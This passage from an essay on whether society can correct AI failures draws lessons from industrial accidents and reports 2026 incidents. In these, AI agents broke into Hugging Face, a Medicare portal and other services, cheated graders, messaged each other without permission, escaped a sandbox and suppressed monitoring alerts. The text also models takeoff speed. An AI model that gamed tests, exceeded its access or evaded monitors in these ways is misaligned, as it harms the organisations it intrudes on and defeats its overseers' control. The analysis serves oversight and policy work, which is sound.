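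This supports the case for trial and error, at least among organisations that survived to launch again. They also found that the size of a failure mattered. Madsen illustrated this with two space shuttle flights. In October 2002 insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during the launch of *Atlantis* and damaged a booster, but the shuttle landed safely and NASA kept flying. Less than four months later, foam damage destroyed *Columbia* and killed its seven astronauts. NASA then stopped shuttle flights for more than two years and redesigned the tank.

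People often treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. Participants judged the lucky manager almost as favourably as the successful one and much more favourably than the one who failed, though all three had made the same decisions. In other experiments, people who knew about near misses chose riskier options.

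If the pattern holds for AI, people may learn least from the warnings that do the least harm. A developer whose safeguards stop an AI's escape at the last moment could take this as proof that the safeguards work. That might be correct if they were designed for such an attempt, but not if the attempt failed by coincidence.

*Learning from Complexity* (Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Sullivan, 2002) examined accidents and incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines generally improved more after problems with several different causes than after problems with the same cause. Haunschild and Sullivan thought that varied causes made airlines investigate more deeply instead of just blaming a pilot. The effect was clearest among specialised airlines.

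None of these studies included a system that could change its behaviour to avoid investigation. A weak seal that makes a rocket fail doesn't become harder to find once engineers look for it, so each investigation makes the next failure less likely. But developers who train a misaligned AI against the behaviour they catch may teach it to avoid getting caught, as in Carlsmith's example of the 100 lies.

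### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied Three Mile Island, doubted that some industries could ever learn enough from accidents to prevent them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways their designers didn't expect and operators can't follow. The second is tight coupling, in which one failure quickly causes the next, leaving little time or slack to intervene.

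At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve, a misleading light and a few reasonable decisions combined into an accident that none of them would have caused alone. Waymo's school-bus fault was complex in the same way. One feature kept cars out of the way of buses and another predicted what buses would do, and together they produced behaviour Waymo hadn't intended. But the cars were only loosely coupled. One car's mistake didn't cause another's, and each car had several ways to avoid hitting a child. The 2003 blackout was both complex and tightly coupled, and its last stage happened too fast for anyone to stop.

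Perrow thought the two properties also require opposite kinds of organisation. People on the spot in a complex system need freedom to investigate and improvise, but a tightly coupled system leaves no time for discussion, so everyone has to follow a central plan at once. More safety devices may not help, since each is another part that can interact with the rest or mislead the operators. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because no management could make them safe enough.

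Other researchers replied that some organisations run such systems for years with very few serious accidents. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied air traffic control and American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck, and called these high-reliability organisations. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists their common features, including redundancy, constant training and a culture of watching for trouble. Leaders set firm common priorities but let staff make decisions on the spot, so these organisations seem to combine the central control and local decision-making that Perrow considered incompatible.

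The list also includes limiting trial and error. A carrier crew learns from small mistakes and drills, but it can't use crashes to find out what is safe. If AI can do irreversible harm, this is a better model for its developers than cars are. But it requires an organisation to put safety ahead of output for years, which is difficult when competitors are trying to release a more capable system first.

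Williams and Yampolskiy also describe an attempt by Samir Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two theories by applying them to different stages of an organisation's life. In their account, an organisation may begin by following good procedures, as high-reliability theory describes. As years pass without an accident, staff take shortcuts that save effort and seem harmless. When an emergency requires everyone to act together exactly as planned, they no longer know how, and the good period ends in the way Perrow describes.

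Shrivastava and colleagues add that an inevitable accident doesn't matter in practice if the system will probably be retired before it happens. That is true of one plant but less true of an industry. If a reactor has one serious accident every 10,000 years on average, its owner will almost certainly close it first. But the world has more than 400 reactors, so at that rate one would have a serious accident about every 25 years. The same applies to AI if many companies run powerful systems and a failure at any one of them could be irreversible.

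Whether a complex AI system is tightly coupled depends partly on how people use it. Arnold and Toner describe a hypothetical power company whose software switches plants on and off as prices change. An engineer elsewhere accidentally publishes false data showing a large surplus of electricity, and the software shuts down several major plants within seconds. The company could loosen the coupling by requiring a person to approve large changes, but it would lose some of the speed it bought the software for. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the related point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that institutions relying on the same AI models might fail at the same time.

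### The conditions for learning

In the cases where people learned from an accident, five conditions held.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it was missing or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| People survived the failure and could still respond | Three Mile Island, where the building contained most of the radioactive material | Texas in 2021, minutes from losing the whole grid |
| Somebody noticed it | Waymo's cars and school buses | FirstEnergy's silent alarm failure |
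| Somebody found the cause | Uber's crash in Tempe | Waymo's school-bus violations after the first repair |
| The remedy reached everyone who needed it | American nuclear plants after 1979 | The warning from Davis-Besse in 1977; Texas after 2011 |
| Somebody could stop the system and was willing to | The freeway ban in California | Peach Bottom before the regulator closed it |

The conditions don't all have to hold at once. The DMV stopped Waymo's freeway driving before anyone had fully explained the failures, which gave Waymo time to look for the cause. But the other conditions can't help without survival, and people have no reason to use their powers if they don't notice a failure.

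A sufficiently capable misaligned AI could defeat the second condition by behaving well whenever it might be observed. The precedent of self-driving cars offers little reassurance here, because cars fail in public, where bus cameras and passers-by can record them even if the company doesn't. Much of what an AI agent does happens inside computers, and the only record may be one that the agent can alter. Separate logs that the agent can't access would restore some of the independence that the Atlanta television station provided.

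An AI could also mislead people about the cause of a failure. Failures can be hard to understand even when nobody is concealing anything. General Electric needed weeks to find an ordinary programming error, and engineers learned how much of the Three Mile Island core had melted only when they got cameras inside it years later. An AI that helped with the investigation could suggest a plausible but wrong explanation. People might then repair something irrelevant and restart the system with more confidence than before.

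Stopping an AI is easy if it runs only on its developer's computers and nobody depends on it, but harder if it has copied itself elsewhere or runs something people can't do without. A later section examines whether an AI could get that far. An AI that could prevent people from stopping it might also violate the first condition, by causing a failure that left nobody able to respond.

But correction can fail even if an AI does nothing to prevent it. Companies may neglect remedies on their own, as Texas's power companies did with no adversary interfering. A regulator may have no power to act, and an owner may stand to lose too much money to switch the AI off. Better institutions would help with these problems even if alignment turned out to be easy, and governments can build them using methods that already work, such as compulsory reporting and the power to withdraw a permit.

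AI developers who run a model on their own servers have an advantage over the power companies, because they can replace every copy at once, as Waymo did with its software. They can't do this with models whose files they have published, because other people keep their own copies. A repair at one company also doesn't reach its rivals' models unless the companies share what they know, as the nuclear companies eventually did.

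The comparison with cars therefore works fairly well for AI systems that can't hide their failures or resist being switched off, including slightly misaligned ones. It works less well as systems get better at hiding failures and resisting shutdown, whether that happens in 2028 or 2060.

The speed of takeoff matters because these corrections took very different amounts of time. Uber stopped its cars within a day. Waymo needed eight weeks to install its first school-bus repair, and regulators were still checking it a year later. The nuclear companies created INPO within nine months but needed years to reduce shutdowns, and the electricity industry took four decades to get compulsory standards. A takeoff of a few weeks would be over before a repair like Waymo's first could be finished. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for many such repairs, but not for a reform as slow as the grid's. If AGI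 arrived late, people would have more time to build institutions like INPO beforehand, as long as they didn't wait for an accident before starting.

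## How developers and governments responded to AI incidents

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, also compare AI with cars. Their essay, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), likens AI safeguards to seat belts, traffic laws and better roads. They want society to be able to withstand disasters caused by AI and recover quickly. In 2026 AI agents broke into several organisations' computers without anyone telling them to, so there is now some evidence of how quickly developers and governments can correct capable AI.

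### The warnings before Hugging Face

OpenAI had its first warning about six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to delete the agents' messages, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed. The leaders of that response didn't know about the messages or understand what they meant. By 8 July, the agents were communicating with one another and reaching the internet again.

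The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it didn't know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Meanwhile the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI says one of its security alerts led it to investigate on 19 July. It connected the activity to the Hugging Face breach the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

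Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the attack in about two days, before OpenAI, the developer, knew about it. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations eight days after the break-in started and 54 days after 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet without permission.

According to OpenAI's August account, its own alert came first and it notified Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November, contradicts this. It says that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. If the complaint is right, OpenAI's monitoring played no part in the discovery. No court has tested the complaint's allegations.

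METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that may be misaligned, published an independent analysis in August. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warnings in May and OpenAI's discovery of the attack.

The lasting harm seems to have been small. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests they were trying to pass. It also found that other customers' models and data were unaffected (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). The agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI didn't name at first (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

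### How long discovery and disclosure took

OpenAI took much longer to discover another break-in that had happened three weeks earlier. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved some data that wasn't public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of old agent activity. On 10 September it emailed an address that the agency used for security tips from the public.

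| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19–20 July, after 8–9 days | OpenAI named itself on 21 July, after 10 days | Pauses in training, more monitoring and stricter isolation |
| OpenAI's agent and Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August, within 55 days | The agency was emailed after 84 days; the public knew by 24 September, after 98 | OpenAI promised to notify victims at once; Australia set up a task force |
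| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, three to four months after the first case | Anthropic halted some evaluations |
| OpenAI's model in a training run | 20 September | Within minutes, according to California | By 25 September, within 5 days | An 11-day pause and tighter limits on internet access |

The Australian government was slow too. Staff at the agency opened OpenAI's email a day and a half after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on *Guardian* reporting, the agency didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said Altman hadn't mentioned the breach when they met earlier that month.

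OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. He said it had learned that it is better to share partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. This reliance on OpenAI to disclose the breach is a worse problem than the delay, because only the organisation responsible for the failure knew about it.

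Other cases became public just as unevenly. In September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, but only after journalists reported that a swarm of them had taken over a German one (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Anthropic revealed its three breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Mousicos (2026) covered both companies' cases in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, and Muncaster (2026) reported a fourth Anthropic case on 10 September in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

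### What OpenAI found and changed

OpenAI concluded in a technical report that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's article *OpenAI*. The company identified four kinds of misaligned behaviour: agents cheated, refused to give up on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and took on one another's goals.

The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Many agents already had the answer the test asked for, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so continuing the attack gained them nothing.

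Earlier training had probably made this worse. OpenAI found that similar cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced the cheating. This is roughly what Wentworth warned about, since rewarding results also rewards any misconduct that helps produce them.

Most of this fits Barak's idea of bounded misalignment, because the agents were trying to complete their assigned task. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in. But others stopped focusing on their own task and began collecting credentials and access for the group. That goes slightly beyond what Barak described, but it is still far from a secret plan to seize power.

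OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct, but it hadn't run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had already used hindsight to improve its monitoring when it made the estimate. OpenAI also found that the usual instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such tests.

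A hundredfold reduction is valuable, but it may not be enough when agents run constantly. If a model tried to break in once in 1,000 runs, the safeguards would reduce that to once in 100,000, which is still ten attempts in a million runs. The comparison also measures how well the safeguards restrain the model, so it is little evidence of whether the model would behave well without them.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In this form of training, a model tries tasks and developers reward the results they want. In an August statement, OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. It is also training models to stop and say so when a task is impossible.

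Under a new OpenAI rule, when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI wants shutdown for severe problems to eventually be fully automatic.

### The escape on 20 September

Less than four weeks after OpenAI described those changes, a research model in a training run got out of its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, as summarised by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but no automatic system stopped the run, and it continued for another two hours before people intervened. If OpenAI classed the alert as severe, that would be four times the 30-minute limit.

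Two hours is also far less than eight days. Monitoring had improved greatly since July, and the delay was now in stopping a failure rather than noticing it. Two hours made little difference when an agent was asking a chatbot for help, but could matter much more if an agent were copying itself to other computers.

OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. It had teams of its own agents look for ways out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed before training resumed on 1 October. The company said it hadn't found a route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, according to a statement reproduced in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

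Outsiders were more cautious. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the state's account of a further disclosure in early October that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

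In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests. If the report is right, OpenAI caught that failure before it could affect any customers. In November the business magazine Inc. Russia mentioned reports of a delay to a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed that any delay was linked to the security incidents.

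### Pauses without a promise

Anthropic also said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Two weeks later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay behind the call for restraint mentioned earlier. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes his warning that a more capable swarm with similar faults might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

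But in February, five months before the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing dangerous models. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A company might want that exception because the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues. However, a promise with this exception would often stop applying when it was needed. Companies are most likely to be closely matched when competition is fiercest, which is also when they are most tempted to neglect safety.

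OpenAI still says it will slow or stop work that it can't make safe enough, and it cites its pause after the Hugging Face incident as an example. The pauses of 2026 show that a leading developer can stop valuable work for days or weeks. But the company itself judged when the danger was great enough to stop, what to fix and when it was safe to resume. Nobody outside the company could have kept the training paused the way California's DMV kept Waymo off the freeways.

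In November OpenAI announced that it would give four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. The reviewers should still learn far more than they could from a finished product. But a company that chooses which period reviewers can inspect can leave out the one that matters. OpenAI did this, perhaps unintentionally, when it limited the August analysis to one week.

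### What governments could do

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California already had a law on the most advanced AI models, but the law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. American officials therefore had to rely mostly on general powers that predate capable AI.

Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the kind of tests that led to the attack until it could show that it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They were in effect asking for a safety case, but their letter couldn't compel OpenAI to write one. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, which it announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney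 General, 2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community at large. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by sending little more than blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had investigated openly and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

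California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI had said it was spending more than that every day, over $500,000, on reviewing records of possible misalignment. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, and California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it objects to. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

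California's lawsuit is the kind of outside pressure that Hanson expects to keep powerful organisations in line, but it is slow. The state sued four months after the break-in, and a trial could take much longer. By then OpenAI will probably be testing quite different models.

Australia is considering compulsory reporting of security incidents involving AI, and its government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI says it would welcome a reporting requirement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company now promises to notify victims immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Reporting rules would help, but a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. In the Medicare case, a rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery could have removed nearly all of the last 29 days of the delay, but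 it would not have shortened the 55 days before discovery.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court, and Texas's power companies neglected similarly voluntary advice after 2011. Before the July incidents, Illinois had already enacted a law that will require audits of AI developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028. They will have had many years to improve if AGI arrives in the 2040s, but if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, AI will have taken over much of its own development before they begin.

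### Was it a good warning shot?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world. In 2026, a group of AI governance researchers who want to halt work on superintelligence proposed eight criteria for predicting whether a warning shot will lead to effective action. The last column below applies these criteria to the Hugging Face break-in.

| Criterion | What it requires | The Hugging Face break-in |
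|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what people know | Met, since it happened |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to act on it | Depends on how soon AI could do irreversible harm |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Weak |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Met at first, then diluted |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need to change their minds | Partly met |
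| Attributed | People believe that AI caused it | Met |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Partly met |
| Response ready | A workable policy exists and has well-placed supporters | Weak |

The break-in was easier to attribute than some other AI harms might be. Hugging Face recognised that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI confirmed whose agent it was within five days of the announcement. An engineered pandemic could kill millions without anyone ever proving that AI had helped to design the virus. People can also blame AI wrongly. When computer failures hit Microsoft, an airline, a bank and the American aviation regulator in November, the Homeland Security Secretary said on television that a contact of his suspected superintelligence. IBTimes UK reports that investigators traced three of the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of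 network capacity. If officials often raise false alarms like this, people may pay less attention to a real one.

The break-in made a much weaker impression. Nobody was hurt, and few people outside the industry use Hugging Face. The Medicare breach was technically simpler and did little damage, but it dominated the news in Australia because almost everyone there depends on Medicare. Attention may also have faded as the cases multiplied. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most may be trivial, but so many incidents can make even serious ones seem routine.

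Some people who already worried about AI weren't surprised, and California calls the attack entirely foreseeable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff missed or didn't act on several signs. The event could still change the minds of people who thought agents would never carry out such an attack without instructions.

The backlash is hard to measure. In an August survey in Australia, 44% of people saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, but this was before the public knew about the Medicare incident. The lawsuits show hostility towards how OpenAI tests its models, but much of the response has gone into better defences. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, which is sensible but does not slow AI development.

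Spending on defences doesn't count for much under the framework, because its goal is for governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Someone who expects course correction to work could reasonably ignore backlash and ask only whether people found the cause and fixed it. The two sides would then disagree about whether the warning succeeded, even if they agreed about what happened.

According to the framework, there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response, so governments shouldn't wait for one. Others are more hopeful that governments could act without a deadly accident, since politicians would be risking their own lives too. As they point out, governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one, but those governments mostly responded by trying to build the bomb first.

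### Two readings of 2026

These events give considerable support to the view that society can correct AI's failures. The most serious known attack did little lasting harm, and its victim stopped it in two days. Within six weeks, OpenAI had published a detailed account of the causes. It gave up valuable training time to make repairs, and when another model escaped in September, the company noticed in minutes instead of weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan said that known methods would have prevented the July attack, and the hundredfold reduction in OpenAI's later tests fits that claim.

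A pessimist can point out that the failures continued after each repair. OpenAI's first fix, on 5 July, lasted about three days. The much more thorough changes in August didn't prevent the escape in September, and outsiders found further weaknesses after that. Several corrections also depended on luck. Hugging Face happened to be good at detecting intruders, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search its old records.

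The number of incidents doesn't show which reading is right. Most of the cases that came to light in August and September had happened earlier, so they show that OpenAI was searching harder, but not whether its repairs worked. The Medicare breach, for example, came before the Hugging Face attack. The escape of 20 September is the clearest public case of a failure after the August changes. If most of the alleged 80 losses of control happened before those changes, the optimistic reading is much stronger than it seems from the total.

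To find out, someone would have to sort the incidents by when they happened and compare the number in each period with the number of agent runs. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 of the 80 incidents happened before the repairs, during 300 million runs, and 20 happened afterwards, during 50 million. The number of incidents would have fallen by two thirds, but the rate would have doubled, from 0.2 to 0.4 per million runs. The comparison would also have to allow for better monitoring, which finds incidents that the company would once have missed.

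Independent reviewers could estimate the total number of incidents, including those everyone had missed. Suppose OpenAI finds 80 incidents in a set of records. A second team searches the same records without seeing OpenAI's list and finds 40, including 20 that OpenAI also found. OpenAI's search caught half of the second team's incidents. If it caught half of all incidents, there were about 160 (80 × 40 / 20). The true number would be higher if some incidents were hard for both teams to find, for example because agents had hidden them well.

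Surprise tests would show whether people can now stop a failure once they notice it. An outside team could stage an escape without warning the staff on duty and time their shutdown. If the staff regularly finished within 30 minutes, the two hours it took in September would look like an early problem with a new procedure. If they often took longer, adding more monitors would be of limited use.

OpenAI may have corrected the models or only contained them, and which it did is the hardest thing to test. It would have to run new models without the usual safeguards, in a secure environment, on impossible tasks unlike the ones it had used in training. If they stopped and reported the problem, that would be some evidence that the August training had worked. But a model might stop only because it recognised the test, so the result wouldn't settle Carlsmith's worry that a fix may only teach a model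 to avoid detection. Investigators could reconstruct what the agents of 2026 did because the agents mostly wrote it down in plain language. A later model that didn't do this would be much harder to correct, even if its developer had responded perfectly to every earlier incident.

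## How fast AI could advance once it does AI research

OpenAI took eight days to begin stopping its agents in July and two hours to stop the escape in September. Whether that is fast enough depends partly on how much AI improves in the meantime. So far, AI hasn't improved much in eight days. But AI companies now use AI to build its successors, and if that leads to an intelligence explosion, AI could make years of progress in months.

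In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the technology behind today's AI, Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others urged governments to prepare for this. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one is possible, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They focus on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

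When AIs do AI research, they find better ways to train and run AI. The next models are more capable and cheaper to run, so their developer in effect has more and better researchers, which then find further improvements. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI reached their level without costing more to run than it does today. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

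### Does each improvement take longer than the last?

A larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because good ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad argued from the history of drugs and chips. A number called r measures the balance between these two effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power.

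If r is 2, researchers have to multiply their cumulative effort by about 1.4 to double efficiency. If r is 0.5, they have to multiply it by four. In the simplest model, AI does all the research, so each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, the next ones take about 8.5 months, 6 months, 4.2 months and so on, and all the doublings, including the first, fit within about 41 months. If r is 0.5, the next doublings take 24 months, then 48, and progress soon becomes very slow. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

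If r is 2, efficiency in the model reaches 64 times its starting level after about 36 months, then doubles infinitely many times in the next five months. No technology improves without limit, so the model must stop being accurate before those five months end, but AI could become vastly more capable first.

When r is close to 1, takeoff can be fast or slow whether r is above or below 1. If r is 1.1, for example, each doubling takes only 6% less time than the last. At that rate, cutting the doubling time from 12 months to six would take about eight years and a 2,000-fold gain in efficiency.

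Progress can also start with a burst even if r is well below 1. Suppose r is 0.5 and automating research suddenly makes progress eight times faster, so the first doubling takes 1.5 months instead of a year. The next two would take 3 and 6 months. AI would make three years' worth of progress in ten and a half months before slowing to its original pace. That might be enough for a misaligned system to outgrow the tests its developers had relied on.

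### Estimates of r, and the shortage of computing power

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who wrote for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9, with a lot of uncertainty. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, it would become ten times faster within about 18 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

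In the simple model, progress becomes ten times faster after about seven doublings of efficiency if r is 1.9, the top of that range, but only after about 20 if r is 1.2, the bottom. Twenty doublings is a millionfold gain, and software may reach its limits long before that.

The simple model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. A million automated researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill tried to allow for this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They assumed that computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third. In their figures, which come from an AI company, computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, labour 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold.

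Those figures imply an r of just under 1 when labour and computing power grow together. But automation adds only labour. With a fixed number of chips, doubling labour increases total effort by just 26%, which cuts the effective r to a third, about 0.3. Each doubling would then take more than four times as long as the last, so progress from the loop would quickly slow. The same correction would lower even the most optimistic value, 1.9, to about 0.6.

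The same researchers' work therefore supports either an explosion or a fizzle, depending on how much research depends on having more chips. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from data on AI companies' spending. They found that labour could replace computing power fairly easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

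Chan and colleagues consider this question open. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, which would make the shortage serious. But researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and automated researchers might get better at it. Ho and Whitfill want companies to run experiments to settle the question, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much progress each team makes.

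Training runs could also delay progress, because a single run can take three months or more and a larger workforce can't necessarily shorten it. AI may also need data that it can't produce itself. In AI research, it can quickly test whether a change improves a model, whereas a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow. AI could therefore become superhuman at programming and mathematics long before it is superhuman at everything.

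*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises another simplification, that only efficiency matters. It implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Better efficiency lets a company run more copies of an AI, but if none of them can do the hardest parts of the research, even millions may have to wait for a few people to decide what to try. The paper therefore treats the share of research tasks AI can do separately from the amount of work it does on them.

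Some omissions make the simple model too pessimistic about the pace of AI progress. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe software as one of three feedback loops. AI could also design better chips and help manufacture more of them. These loops are slower because they require new factories, but they would relieve the shortage of computing power that might stop the software loop. A takeoff could therefore stall for a while and then speed up again.

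### How long might takeoff last?

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy gave one of the first detailed estimates of how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He gave about a 10% chance that this would take less than three months, 25% less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten. That range includes both fast and slow takeoffs, as defined here.

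In 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden looked at software alone, starting from the point where AI can do all AI research. They thought r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They gave roughly a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress in less than a year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. They call these estimates guesses, and their range for r extends too far on both sides of 1 to support anything firmer.

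Even the milder result would make course correction harder. Waymo took eight weeks to install its first fix for the school-bus problem. If AI progress were ten times faster than today, AI would advance in those eight weeks as much as it now does in about a year and a half. By the time a developer had a fix for a fault in one model, it might already be using a model two generations newer.

### Would one project pull ahead?

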